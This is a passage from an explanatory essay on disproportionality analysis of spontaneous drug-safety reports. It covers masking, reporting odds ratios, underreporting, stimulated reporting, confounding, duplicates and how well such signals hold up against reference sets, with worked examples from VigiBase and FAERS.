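Muscle breakdown appears in 1.2 percent of reports for the drug of interest and in 1 percent of reports for all other drugs (990 of 99,000), so the PRR is 1.2. Excluding the masking drug lowers the background rate to 0.2 percent (190 of 95,000) and raises the PRR to 6. The drug-event pair then passes the rule of Evans and colleagues, which it failed before.

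Maignen, Hauben and Dogné (2017), in *A mathematical framework to quantify the masking effect*, give a formula for this change, the masking ratio. For the PRR it is:

masking ratio = (1 + 800 / 190) / (1 + 4,000 / 95,000) = 5

The drug of interest does not appear in the formula, so the masking drug lowers the reporting ratio for muscle breakdown by about the same factor for any other drug with few reports.

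Many reports of a different event for the same drug can also hide the pair. If a lawsuit prompted 5,000 people to report weight gain with the drug of interest, its 12 cases of muscle breakdown would make up only 0.2 percent of its 6,000 reports, so the PRR would be 1 even with the masking drug removed.

*Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in VigiBase very like the invented one, involving reports of rhabdomyolysis with the antidepressant venlafaxine. Statins, the cholesterol drugs that include cerivastatin, are an established cause of rhabdomyolysis and account for 43 percent of its reports in the database today. By 2003 venlafaxine had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis against 23 expected by chance, and a disproportionality did not emerge until 2010. When the researchers removed the statin reports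 of rhabdomyolysis, the disproportionality was visible in 2003, with 14 reports against 6 expected, so masking had delayed the flag by seven years.

Significant masking seems to be rare in large databases and to affect mostly events with few reports, according to *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014). Removing the strongest masking products revealed 974 more disproportionate product-event pairs in EudraVigilance, some of them true signals, but barely changed the ranking of pairs.

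That reassurance applies to databases with thousands of drugs. In a database of five products, each is likely to be a large part of the background for the other four. Van Holle and Bauchau (2014), in *The upper bound to the Relative Reporting Ratio*, point out that the IC and EBGM implicitly assume that every product and every event makes up a negligible fraction of the database. The observed-to-expected ratio therefore has a ceiling when one event dominates the database, just as it does when one product dominates, and an analyst who sorts complaints into a few broad categories would reach it quickly.

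### The odds ratio as an estimate of relative risk

A case-control study compares people who have a disease with controls drawn from the population that produced the cases. The controls show how common an exposure is in that population, so researchers do not need to count everyone who was exposed. In *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*, Rothman, Lanes and Sacks recommend treating a reporting database the same way, with reports of other events as the controls. They say the ROR can then estimate relative risk (the event's rate with one product divided by its rate with another), whereas the PRR cannot.

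For the ROR to equal λ₁₁ / λ₂₁ in this model, the control event must occur at the same rate with both products, and the reporting term must equal 1. To conclude that the drug itself causes the difference, an analyst must also assume that the two groups of patients would have had the event equally often without either drug.

In the liver example, headache meets the requirement for a control. Drug A has half as many headache reports as drug B but only a quarter as many patients. This mismatch is useful because the headache reports reflect the same twofold reporting habit as the liver reports and so correct for it. An analyst who instead divided by the true numbers of patients would find 80 liver reports per 100,000 patients for drug A and 20 for drug B, a fourfold difference when the true one is twofold. Fusaroli and colleagues likewise note that researchers developed disproportionality analysis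 partly because combining report counts with denominators from another source can add bias.

Itching fails the requirement because drug B causes much more of it. Leaving itching out of the controls moves the ROR from 4 back to 2. Rothman, Lanes and Sacks recommend this kind of deliberate choice.

Choosing better controls can also help account for differences between patients. Fusaroli and colleagues found 167 reports of ischemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked artery) with insulin, against 114 expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that gave diabetes as the reason for treatment, 81 described ischemic stroke with insulin, against 166 expected, so the excess disappeared.

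The same tactic can hide a real effect. Tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukemia, had 70 reports of anemia against 23 expected. Leukemia can itself cause anemia, which is a reason to compare only leukemia patients, and doing so gives 33 reports against 36 expected. But three other leukemia drugs associated with anemia made up about a third of that narrower comparison group, so the restriction probably also hid an effect of the therapy.

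Michel and colleagues (2017), in *Post-marketing Disproportionality Analysis*, object that nobody can check the conditions. All of them worked for the drug company Novartis, which has an interest in discouraging unfavourable comparisons between drugs, but their algebra does not depend on that. They analyse the ratio of two drugs' shares of reports, which is close to the ROR when the event is rare, and derive its exact error:

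ratio of shares / true rate ratio = (fraction of the event's cases reported, A relative to B) / (all reports per unit of use, A relative to B)

In the liver example, the numerator on the right is 2 and the denominator is 1.8 / 0.7, or 2.57. The error is therefore 0.78, which turns the true ratio of 2 into the PRR of 1.56. The error vanishes if both drugs have the same overall reporting rate and the same underreporting of the event. To interpret the result as an effect of the drugs, an analyst must also assume that the patients taking each drug had the same background risk. Michel and colleagues say that analysts cannot verify these conditions from spontaneous reports and that real comparisons can violate them severely.

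They allow that two violations could offset each other exactly, but see "no reason to expect such fine-tuning". This is too pessimistic. If people report everything about drug A twice as readily, the top and bottom of the fraction both double, so the ratio stays the same without any coincidence. But an analyst can't assume that no reporting habit is specific to one drug-event combination, or that the comparison group has the same mix of events for both drugs. The objection holds on those two points, and better controls reduce the problem but don't show that it is gone.

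Rothman, Lanes and Sacks are right about which ratio to calculate and about the value of choosing controls, and they acknowledge that treating the reports as a case-control study exposes weaknesses in the data. Michel and colleagues are right that an analyst who has only the reports should not present the result as a relative risk. Fusaroli and colleagues apply the same restriction even to adjusted ratios. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) restricts the use of such data mainly to finding associations.

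We can't verify that reporting habits cancel out, but the larger the ratio, the less plausible it is that they alone produced it. Van der Heijden and colleagues found an ROR of 10.8 for severe allergic reactions with the painkiller diclofenac. For reporting habits alone to produce that, people would have to report such reactions, relative to other reactions, nearly eleven times as readily with diclofenac as with other drugs, which the researchers thought unlikely. Their overall ROR for diuretics and heart failure was 1.58. A 58 percent difference in reporting would explain it, and so might the use of diuretics to treat heart failure.

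## Underreporting, stimulated reporting and other distortions in drug data

Van der Heijden and colleagues thought an elevenfold difference in reporting was unlikely for diclofenac, but researchers have measured differences that large between types of reaction. Such differences bias a comparison of two drugs and two events only if people report one drug-event pair more readily than their habits with that drug and that event would predict, which is much harder to show.

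### Underreporting

To measure underreporting, researchers count events independently, for example by monitoring patients closely, and then check how many reached the reporting system. For coding agents, the equivalent would be examining sessions in which the developer never objected. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 43 estimates from 37 studies in 12 countries. The median estimate was that 94 percent of reactions went unreported, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82 to 98 percent. Within that middle half, the probability that a reaction was reported varied ninefold, from 2 to 18 percent, although some of the spread probably comes from differences between countries and methods.

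Sales figures offer another way to estimate underreporting. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*, compared spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with reactions per 10,000 daily doses in a study that actively followed patients. The independent count can be wrong too. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders and spontaneously reported adverse drug reactions*, matched UK reports with hospital records for 20 types of reaction. The number of reports ranged from 0 to 130 percent of hospital episodes, and from 7 to 168 percent for fatal reactions. Since reports can't cover more than 100 percent of the events that occurred, for some reactions the hospital records must have missed cases or the two sources must have counted different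 things.

People are more likely to report severe reactions than milder ones, but many severe reactions still go unreported. Bai (2025), in *Methodological Challenges in the Identification of Drug-Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting System*, cites estimates that the UK system receives fewer than 10 percent of serious reactions and 2 to 4 percent of the others. In studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, Hazell and Shakir found a median of 85 percent unreported, which is lower than their overall median of 94 percent but still high. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, the Canadian system received reports of only 4 percent of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis over six years, even though this reaction is very hard to overlook because large areas of skin die and peel away. The same review cites a single Australian centre where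 staff had reported 72 percent of 81 severe skin reactions. One centre is weak evidence about a whole country, but the gap suggests that reporting can depend as much on where a reaction happens as on how severe it is.

The data also depend on who reports. A patient can report itching, but not a rise in liver enzymes that nobody has told her about. A drug sold without a prescription may therefore have fewer reports of harms that only a laboratory can detect, which would lower its ratio for those harms. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updates a 2009 review that found knowledge and attitudes strongly related to underreporting among health professionals. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviews the reasons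 patients give for not reporting.

Uniform underreporting reduces statistical power, the ability to detect a disproportionality that is really there. Suppose people reported everything one-tenth as often as in the first invented table, where 30 reports named both the drug and the event. The four counts would fall to 3, 97, 20 and 9,880. The ROR would still be 15.3, but its 95 percent interval would widen from 10.4–22.5 to 4.5–52. The lower limit of the IC would drop from 2.8 to 0.2, so the pair would only just pass. The count of three is also an average, and there would be a 42 percent chance of two or fewer reports, in which case the three-report rule would miss the pair.

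When a drug-event pair is underreported at a different rate from other pairs, its ratio is biased, as the liver-injury example in the previous section showed. Collecting more reports restores lost statistical power, but it doesn't remove this bias and only narrows the interval around the biased ratio.

Most of the measurements above concern differences between reactions, countries or reporters. As the previous section showed, differences between reactions cancel when an analyst compares two drugs on two events, so a figure like 94 percent is little help in judging how biased a ratio is. Cases in which reporting of one drug-event pair changed suddenly are better evidence of bias.

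### Publicity and safety alerts

Stimulated reporting is an increase in reports without an increase in events. When it happens because people have heard that a drug causes a particular event, researchers call it notoriety bias. The clearest example is the false alarm about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Up to 1998, VigiBase held one report of autism with the vaccine, against 0.03 expected. Fusaroli and colleagues found 42 reports for 1999, after a fraudulent paper had claimed a link, against 0.4 expected. Adding half a report to both figures, as the IC does, still leaves a ratio of 47, because this shrinkage protects against small numbers but doesn't correct for reports prompted by the same news. Autism was also disproportionately reported with other vaccines.

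Bai rates notoriety bias as low in FAERS but potentially large in the French national database. French researchers compared reports there before and after four safety alerts:

| Drug and event | Reports before | Reports after | ROR before (95% interval) | ROR after (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pergolide, heart-valve disease | 0 | 63 | None | 9,400 (4,300–20,000) |
| Infliximab, tuberculosis | 2 | 7 | 1,500 (130–18,000) | 430 (110–1,700) |
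| Statins except cerivastatin, rhabdomyolysis | 25 | 63 | 5.8 (3.8–9.0) | 9.4 (7.0–13.0) |
| Atypical antipsychotics, stroke | 1 | 16 | 0.10 (0.01–0.63) | 1.10 (0.70–1.90) |

The number of reports rose in all four cases, but the ROR for infliximab fell. Under the rule that requires three reports and a lower limit above 1, pergolide and infliximab went from unflagged to flagged. The rule flagged statins both times and never flagged antipsychotics. Of the 63 pergolide cases, 5 had occurred before the alert, and these are the best evidence of stimulated reporting because they could have been reported earlier. The other 58 are harder to interpret because doctors look for the disease after an alert, so they may find real cases they would previously have missed or attributed to something else.

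The largest American test of whether FDA alerts stimulate reporting found almost no effect. Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, compared the number of reports before and after alerts for 100 drugs. As a control, they repeated the comparison for drugs with enough history, using a sham alert date five quarters before the real one. Over two quarters, reports rose by at least half for 7 of 43 drugs after the real alert and for 7 of 43 after the sham. Among 61 pairs of a drug and the event named in its alert, reports rose that much for 10 pairs after the real alert and 14 after the sham. Over four quarters, the median change for these pairs was -5 percent after the real alert and +59 percent after the sham.

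The four-quarter result makes it look as though alerts reduce reporting, but I think that is an artefact of the design.

The sham alert is a poor control because the four quarters after it are also the four quarters before the real one. Reports of the event rose during that year, which is presumably part of why the FDA acted, and then levelled off.

The study also left out any pair with fewer than five reports in the quarter of the alert or the quarter before it, so it would have excluded a case like pergolide. Four of the five authors worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., and the study relied on a platform built for mining FAERS. Hoffman and colleagues did find a few drugs with clear increases, and they cite Italian research in which three of four warnings led to more reports. Their results are good evidence that a typical US alert about an already familiar problem doesn't cause a large increase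 in reports, but they provide little evidence about pairs that hardly anyone had reported before.

### The Weber effect

The Weber effect is the claim that reports about a drug peak at the end of its second year on the market and then decline. The usual explanation is that doctors pay more attention to a new drug. Official programmes may also contribute. Japan runs special surveillance just after launch, and *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues, 2015) notes that this surveillance may affect how readily professionals report.

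Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014) looked for the Weber effect in 62 drugs approved from 2006 to 2010. Bai cites their study and a later one by Arora as evidence that most modern reporting to FAERS does not follow this pattern. In their paper on alerts, Hoffman's team suggests that regulators and the health industry now put more emphasis on reporting after approval. However, Cutroneo and colleagues still name the Weber effect as a likely reason disproportionality analysis works well for drugs with less than five years on the market.

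When reporting does peak, the peak biases the reporting odds ratio (ROR) only if the extra reports are disproportionately about particular reactions, such as unexpected ones. A peak in raw counts may just reflect growing use of the drug.

A drug's age also matters because analysts usually calculate ratios from all the reports to date. After a television programme about SSRIs, a class of antidepressants, escitalopram received a small number of extra reports, but they had a large relative effect because the drug had been on sale for only a short time. For older SSRIs, years of earlier reports diluted the effect of the extra ones.

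### A known interaction during the COVID-19 pandemic

Ritonavir, an antiviral, blocks an enzyme that breaks down the cholesterol drug atorvastatin. Taking the two together can raise atorvastatin to levels that damage muscle. Doctors knew this from years of using ritonavir to treat HIV. In late 2021 the FDA authorised Paxlovid, which contains ritonavir, for COVID-19. FAERS reports naming Paxlovid rose from 18 that year to 26,690 in 2022.

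Bai examined how this affected the known signal. One of the measures, Omega, compares the number of reports that name both drugs and the event with the number expected if the drugs did not interact. Like the IC, Omega is a base-2 logarithm with shrinkage, and a value of 0 means no sign of an interaction.

| Reports | Naming both drugs | Of these, naming muscle damage | Omega, compared with all drugs | Omega, compared with statins only |
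|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2000 to 2019 | 614 | 180 (29%) | 0.66 | −0.04 |
| 2020 to 2023, without Paxlovid | 516 | 320 (62%) | 1.50 | 0.48 |
| 2020 to 2023, with Paxlovid | 2,020 | 365 (18%) | 0.29 | 0.49 |

Paxlovid added 1,504 reports that named both drugs, but only 45 of them mentioned muscle damage. Omega fell from 1.50 to 0.29 when measured against all drugs, although ritonavir still blocked the same enzyme. Bai suggests that the many reports about other events diluted the signal, which is a form of masking.

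Publicity is only one possible cause, because the patients also changed. The mean age in reports of muscle damage that named an antiviral but not atorvastatin rose from 46 before the pandemic to 57 once Paxlovid was included. A course of Paxlovid also lasts only five days, so the true risk of muscle damage may well have been lower than in people who take ritonavir for years.

The jump from 29 to 62 percent is strange too. Bai suggests that doctors under pressure became less careful about combining the drugs. But in the first part of the pandemic, muscle-damage reports that named both drugs listed about 31 medicines on average, compared with 13 for reports that named only one. Repeated reports about a small group of very ill patients could produce the same pattern, even though the analysis removed duplicates.

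### Confounding by indication

Confounding by indication occurs when the condition a drug treats (its indication) causes the event, giving the drug a high ratio for that event even if it is harmless. For example, early disproportionality analyses linked SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs, to acute kidney injury. Diabetes itself damages kidneys, so patients on these drugs would have more kidney problems than most people in the database anyway.

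Hammad, Naylor and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, report that the signal disappeared when analysts used an active comparator, meaning drugs that similar patients take. Later studies suggested that SGLT2 inhibitors may even protect the kidneys. The four authors work for the drug company Takeda and want tighter limits on publishing such signals, but the example does not depend on that view.

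Reports sometimes list the disease a drug treats as a side effect of the drug. Lanadelumab treats only hereditary angioedema, an inherited disorder that causes swelling. Fusaroli and colleagues found 1,707 VigiBase reports listing that disorder as an event with the drug, against 0.6 expected. A statistical screen would rank this pair near the top, even though no drug can cause an inherited disease.

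### Duplicates and near-copies

A patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may each report the same case. Panajotovikj and Mestres's counts imply that about 23 percent of FAERS reports are duplicates. If every report appeared twice, the ROR would not change, but its confidence interval would be about 30 percent too narrow on the logarithmic scale. Duplicating only one pair's reports also inflates its ratio, as in the first invented table.

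Lawsuits can generate nearly identical reports about different people. The cancer drug docetaxel had 886 VigiBase reports of anhedonia, an inability to feel pleasure, against 101 expected. Fusaroli and colleagues noticed that 95 percent of them listed the same seven events: anhedonia, hair loss, anxiety, discomfort, emotional distress, injury and pain. Only six other reports in the database had that combination. Most of the docetaxel reports arrived in 2018 and 2019, probably because of a single court case. Excluding reports that listed all seven events left 67 anhedonia reports against 97 expected, so the disproportionality disappeared. Two FDA officials have also written that reports from litigation can affect signal detection, as Brennan (2019) describes in *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals*.

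### Missing fields

*Is it appropriate to conduct a disproportionality analysis using a spontaneous reporting database* (Noguchi, Tachi and Yoshimura, 2025) discusses a study of whether higher doses of the cancer drug ibrutinib led to more reports of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. VigiBase had 33,623 adult reports for the drug, but only 18,498 gave the daily dose. Dropping the other 45 percent is safe only if their doses were similar to the recorded ones, and there is little reason to assume they were.

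Suppose each of two doses has 100 reports of atrial fibrillation and 900 of other events, so the ROR between the doses is 1. Reporters record the dose in half of the reports of other events. For atrial fibrillation, they record it in 80 percent of high-dose reports, because they suspect the dose mattered, and in 40 percent of low-dose reports. The reports that state the dose then include 80 of atrial fibrillation and 450 of other events for the high dose, and 40 and 450 for the low dose, so the ROR is 2.

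### Partial remedies

Analysts can correct for some of these problems by stratifying, which means calculating the expected count separately within groups such as age bands, or by excluding some reports from the comparison. Fusaroli and colleagues give several examples from VigiBase:

| Drug and event | Observed and expected, all reports | Reports kept | Observed and expected, after |
|---|---|---|---|
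| Polio vaccine, slow growth | 36 and 11 | Ages 28 days to 2 years | 34 and 31 |
| Hydrochlorothiazide, cough | 512 and 455 | Those not naming an ACE inhibitor | 322 and 331 |
| Finasteride, breast cancer | 59 and 47 | Men | 47 and 1 |
| Pembrolizumab, heart failure | 359 and 152 | Serious reports | 261 and 291 |

Polio vaccine is falsely associated with slow growth in drug-safety reports because very young children receive the vaccine and are also the patients in whom doctors notice slow growth. The blood-pressure drug hydrochlorothiazide is falsely associated with coughing because patients often take it with an ACE inhibitor, a type of drug known to cause coughing. Correcting for age in the first case and for the other drug in the second removes these associations. Correcting for sex reveals an association between finasteride and breast cancer that was hidden because mostly men take the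 drug and breast cancer is rare in men. This association may not be causal, since registry studies of finasteride and male breast cancer disagree.

Restricting the data to serious reports can hide a well-established harm, as it does with heart failure and the cancer drug pembrolizumab. Heart failure makes a report serious, but so does having cancer. The restriction therefore keeps many pembrolizumab reports about milder events, which make heart failure look less prominent. Epidemiologists call this collider bias. *Causal Inference Tools for Pharmacovigilance* (2025) recommends drawing a diagram of what influences what, which can help an analyst spot this bias before choosing a restriction.

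Stratifying also requires reports to include the field used to divide them. Noguchi and colleagues cite figures showing that the share of FAERS reports without an age rose from 21.9 percent in 2002 to 43.8 percent in 2018. Many reports also omit the reason for treatment, so the group with no recorded diabetes still contains people with diabetes. Stratifying leaves fewer reports in each group, and testing several groups produces more false alarms.

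Restricting the comparison to similar drugs dealt with the kidney signal for SGLT2 inhibitors. In the ritonavir study, it also kept the result steady when Paxlovid arrived (0.48 without Paxlovid and 0.49 with it). But it gave −0.04 for the years before the pandemic, when the interaction was already known. All statins can damage muscle, so comparing atorvastatin only with other statins leaves a smaller difference to detect. A smaller comparison group is also more vulnerable to masking and to a burst of publicity about any one of its drugs.

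Hoffman and colleagues removed duplicates by keeping the earliest report for each identification number, but this rule misses duplicates with different numbers, such as a patient's report and the manufacturer's report of the same case. More aggressive rules risk deleting real cases. Some of the patients in the docetaxel reports may really have had anhedonia, but the filter removed all the reports.

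To check for the effect of publicity, Fusaroli and colleagues suggest following the ratio over time and comparing it with the dates of warnings and lawsuits. A jump just after a news story suggests that publicity may have prompted the reports, but a newly emerging harm can also cause a sudden jump, and a warning may change who takes the drug. Using only the reports from before the publicity avoids this distortion but discards everything doctors learned afterwards, and for pergolide it would have left no reports.

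## How well drug-safety signals have held up

False alarms such as the one about autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine show that disproportionality can mislead. To measure how often it does, researchers use a reference set, a list of drug-event pairs they have already classed as true or false. They calculate the statistic for every pair and see how well it separates the two groups.

### Scoring a detection method

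Suppose a reference set has three true pairs, with RORs of 8, 3 and 1.5, and four false pairs, with RORs of 4, 1.2, 1 and 0.7. Sensitivity is the share of true pairs that a rule flags, and specificity is the share of false pairs that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that fall on true pairs. All three depend on the threshold:

| Flag if the ROR is above | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
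|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| 1.1 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 |

The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true pair scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. The three true pairs and four false pairs here give 12 comparisons. The ROR of 8 is higher than all four false pairs' RORs, and the RORs of 3 and 1.5 are each higher than three of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

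A high positive predictive value on a reference set is weak evidence of a high one in routine screening, because true pairs make up a much larger share of a reference set than of a database. On a set of 62 true and 75 false pairs, a rule with 60 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity would flag about 37 true pairs and 7 or 8 false ones, for a predictive value of 83 percent. If an agency applied the same rule to 10,000 pairs of which 100 were true, it would flag 60 true pairs and 990 false ones, for a predictive value of 6 percent.

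### Testing on known reactions and on new ones

The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), a US research programme, produced a widely used reference set of 165 true and 234 false drug-event pairs. It covers 181 drugs and four serious events: heart attack, acute kidney failure, acute liver injury and bleeding in the upper gut. Harpaz, DuMouchel and colleagues (2017), in *Toward multimodal signal detection of adverse drug reactions*, left out 40 of the false pairs because an earlier critique had warned they might be misclassified. With reports up to the end of 2013, FAERS alone had an AUC of 0.78. Combining it with insurance claims and web searches raised the AUC to 0.87.

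Performance varies by event. On 325 of the OMOP pairs, the FDA's gamma-Poisson method had an AUC of 0.89 for gut bleeding and 0.88 for kidney failure, but only 0.70 for heart attacks. Heart attacks are common among people who take no suspect drug, which probably makes the drug-related ones harder to pick out.

These scores are probably too high. Experts often decide which pairs are true by reading the medical literature and spontaneous reports, so testing a method on the same reports is partly circular. Harpaz and colleagues acknowledge this and advise against taking their figures as absolute measures of performance. Publicity is another problem, because doctors who know about a reaction may report it more readily or stop giving the drug to patients at risk.

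In *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*, Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues (2014) compiled drug-event pairs to test detection of reactions that were not yet well known. They started with 975 entries from the label changes that the FDA announced in 2013 and removed those that were not really new, were too vague or would be hard to identify in data, which left 62 true pairs. For the false pairs, they randomly recombined the same drugs and events and kept 75 combinations that the drugs' labels did not mention. A few of these may be real but undiscovered reactions.

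They then calculated the EBGM using only the reports that had arrived by various dates:

| Reports up to | AUC | Median EBGM, true pairs | Median EBGM, false pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 0.70 | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| End of 2009 | 0.72 | 1.40 | 0.60 |
| End of 2011 | 0.77 | 1.68 | 0.54 |
| End of 2012 | 0.82 | 1.65 | 0.55 |
| Third quarter of 2013 | 0.81 | 1.65 | 0.59 |

The reports up to the end of 2012 all came before the label changes and gave an AUC of 0.82, so publicity from the changes does not explain the high scores at the bottom of the table. But the FDA may begin investigating up to two years before it revises a label, and some doctors may have read about the reaction by then. The AUC of 0.70 for 2007 is therefore a better guide to how well a screen finds problems that nobody is looking for yet. With only 137 pairs, each AUC is uncertain by roughly 0.08 in either direction.

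Even with all the reports available in 2013, the median EBGM of the true pairs was only 1.65. A pair's EB05 is lower than its EBGM, so the usual requirement of an EB05 of at least 2 would have missed at least half of the true pairs.

Statistical screening can give useful early warning. *Reducing the noise in signal detection of adverse drug reactions* (2014) reports that disproportionality methods have found signals years earlier than traditional manual review, but leave reviewers with many flags to check. In one French comparison, an automated screen found 87 percent of the past signals that had more than three reports, on average 15.8 months before the national committee began to investigate them. However, the comparison covers only problems that the committee eventually noticed.

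### The choice of statistic and the choice of threshold

PROTECT, a European research consortium, compiled a reference set of adverse reactions to 220 products. Its researchers then tested 15 signal-detection algorithms, based on five disproportionality methods, in four company databases, one national database and two international ones. They recalculated every month which product-reaction pairs each algorithm would flag, and measured its sensitivity and precision (positive predictive value).

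No method was best overall. *PROTECT* (2016), the European Medicines Agency's summary of the project, calls many of the measures "equally effective" and the choice of threshold "fundamental". It recommends choosing a statistic that is easy to implement and interpret, and testing any system on the database where it will be used. It makes sense that the measures perform similarly, because they all start from the same four counts and differ mainly in how they treat small numbers.

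*Combining a Pharmacological Network Model with a Bayesian Signal Detection Algorithm* (2022) also found little difference between two of the standard measures, the IC and the EBGM, using FAERS reports from 2004 to 2009. Their AUCs were 0.67 and 0.66 on 1,148 pairs from SIDER, a database of known side effects, and 0.62 and 0.60 on 158 OMOP pairs. Harpaz and colleagues obtained a far higher AUC of 0.78 with an IC-type statistic, using a larger part of the OMOP set and many more years of reports. The data and the choice of test pairs evidently mattered much more than the formula.

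Some comparisons make the statistics look more different than they are because they test each method at a single threshold. In *Post-marketing surveillance study on influenza vaccine in South Korea* (2022), the IC had a specificity of 94.7 percent. A tree-based scan statistic, which can search groups of related reactions as well as single ones, had a specificity of 62.5 percent but the highest sensitivity, at 77.8 percent. It also had the highest AUC, at 70.1 percent, but that figure is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, so it describes only one threshold. A stricter threshold would have raised the scan statistic's specificity and lowered its sensitivity.

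Later work by Harpaz and colleagues, which also used the 2013 label changes, shows more clearly how many false alarms a looser threshold adds. They combined FAERS with insurance claims and the medical literature, and set the threshold for each reaction by how many false pairs scored at least as high. When they let through 5 percent of the false pairs, they detected the true reactions an average of 3.5 years before the label change. Letting through 30 percent added only about one more year of warning but produced six times as many false alarms. FAERS alone gave between 7 and 22 months less warning than the combination, depending on the threshold. About a tenth of the reactions went undetected before the label change at every threshold they tried.

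Adjusting for known distortions seems to help more than switching statistics. On the FDA's reports and the OMOP set, algorithms that dealt with confounding and masking performed better than those that did not. PROTECT found that subgrouping, which calculates a separate ratio for each age group, country or continent, improved precision the most. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice* (2017), subgrouping by age and country also worked better than stratification, which combines the groups into a single adjusted ratio.

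The antibiotic ceftriaxone shows why separate ratios for different age groups can be better. VigiBase as a whole has slightly fewer reports of hepatitis with the drug than expected, 297 against 350, so a review of crude ratios would miss the signal. But Fusaroli and colleagues found 89 reports against 47 expected among patients aged 75 and over, an excess that a single adjusted ratio could have averaged away. A study of risk groups had already identified this signal, and hepatitis is now on the drug's label.

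PROTECT also found that precision declines over a product's life, regardless of method. Hammad and colleagues suggest reasons including wider use of older drugs in more varied patients, a buildup of unrelated reports, and changes in publicity. An agency may therefore need to revisit a threshold that worked well when a drug was new.

### How closely the ratios follow measured risks

A high AUC means that true reactions tend to score higher than false ones, but it doesn't show that a larger ratio indicates a larger risk. In the invented reference set, the AUC would still be 0.83 even if the pair with the ROR of 1.5 carried the greatest risk of the three true pairs.

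*New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) describes two studies that compared the ratios with risks from controlled studies. Beau-Lejdstrom and colleagues selected 150 drugs at random from the US database and looked for matching evidence in Cochrane reviews, which pool earlier studies, mostly clinical trials. They could compare 125 adverse effects of six drugs, and found only a weak correlation between the RORs and the odds ratios in the reviews. Maciá-Martínez and colleagues took 15 drug-event pairs that had already led to regulatory action in Europe, and found a significant correlation between the ratios and relative risks from observational studies.

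The second result looks better, but Loke and colleagues point out that the researchers chose pairs they already knew to be important, which could have favoured agreement. Statistical significance also doesn't establish close agreement, because with 15 pairs a correlation of about 0.51 passes the conventional test while leaving roughly three-quarters of the variation unexplained.

The reports may not be the only reason for the weak correlation in the first study. Trials record few cases of rare harms, so their odds ratios for those harms are imprecise, and random error in either measure weakens a correlation. The study also covered only six drugs, though it included 125 effects. Still, its random selection makes it the better guide to what happens when an analyst looks up a ratio without knowing in advance that the reaction is real.

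For someone who wants to rank risks, even a moderate correlation leaves a lot of mistakes. If the logarithms of the ratios and of the true relative risks both follow a bell curve, the chance of putting two randomly chosen pairs in the right order is:

chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

A correlation of 0.5 gives a 67 percent chance of putting two relative risks in the right order, and a correlation of 0.8 gives an 80 percent chance, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Ranking failures by how often they occur would also require the background rate of each one, which the reports do not contain.

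### The dispute over comparing drugs

The weak correlation with Cochrane reviews also supports Michel and colleagues against Rothman, Lanes and Sacks, who would use the ROR to estimate relative risk. Michel and colleagues object to comparing drugs this way because nobody can verify the necessary conditions. Beau-Lejdstrom and colleagues concluded from the weak correlation that analysts cannot rely on disproportionality to judge the actual risk of a reaction. The three prostate-cancer drugs ranked in a different order in the US and Japanese databases, which also supports Michel and colleagues.

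Hammad and colleagues go further and object to calling disproportionality analysis a "study design" or using the terms "comparators" and "non-cases". They say this language suggests a structured control group that does not exist. They are right that readers may misunderstand the terms, but their own example of SGLT2 inhibitors and kidney injury shows that an active comparator can expose a false alarm.

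They are similarly wary of subgroups, and warn that an apparent difference between men and women may come from how each group seeks care, which drugs doctors prescribe to them, or how often they get the disease in question. This warning can be reconciled with PROTECT's finding that subgrouping improves precision, because PROTECT used subgroups to decide which pairs to investigate. That can work, as it did with ceftriaxone. Showing that a drug is more dangerous for women than for men is harder, because the analyst would need to know how many of each took it and how readily each reported problems.

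Comparing drugs is a reasonable way to test whether a signal persists against a fairer set of background reports. Ranking drugs by reporting odds ratio (ROR) is reasonable only if the differences are very large and a study with known exposure finds differences in the same direction.

### Signals that nobody followed up

Agencies investigate the drug-event pairs they flag, but academic researchers can now download the same data and publish signals of their own with no obligation to investigate them. In a letter to the *British Medical Journal*, Khouri and colleagues asserted that the number of such papers had grown exponentially and that most of their signals went unnoticed or unresolved.

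Loke and colleagues tested this assertion. In June 2023, they searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and screened 414 titles and abstracts from 2017 to 2021. They looked for studies that had searched broadly for side effects of one drug or drug class and described some of the results as new. They excluded studies of vaccines and studies that set out to test a particular suspicion. The remaining studies reported 56 suspected new reactions to 24 drugs. For each reaction, they searched PubMed for later research and used Google Scholar to check every paper that had cited the original study.

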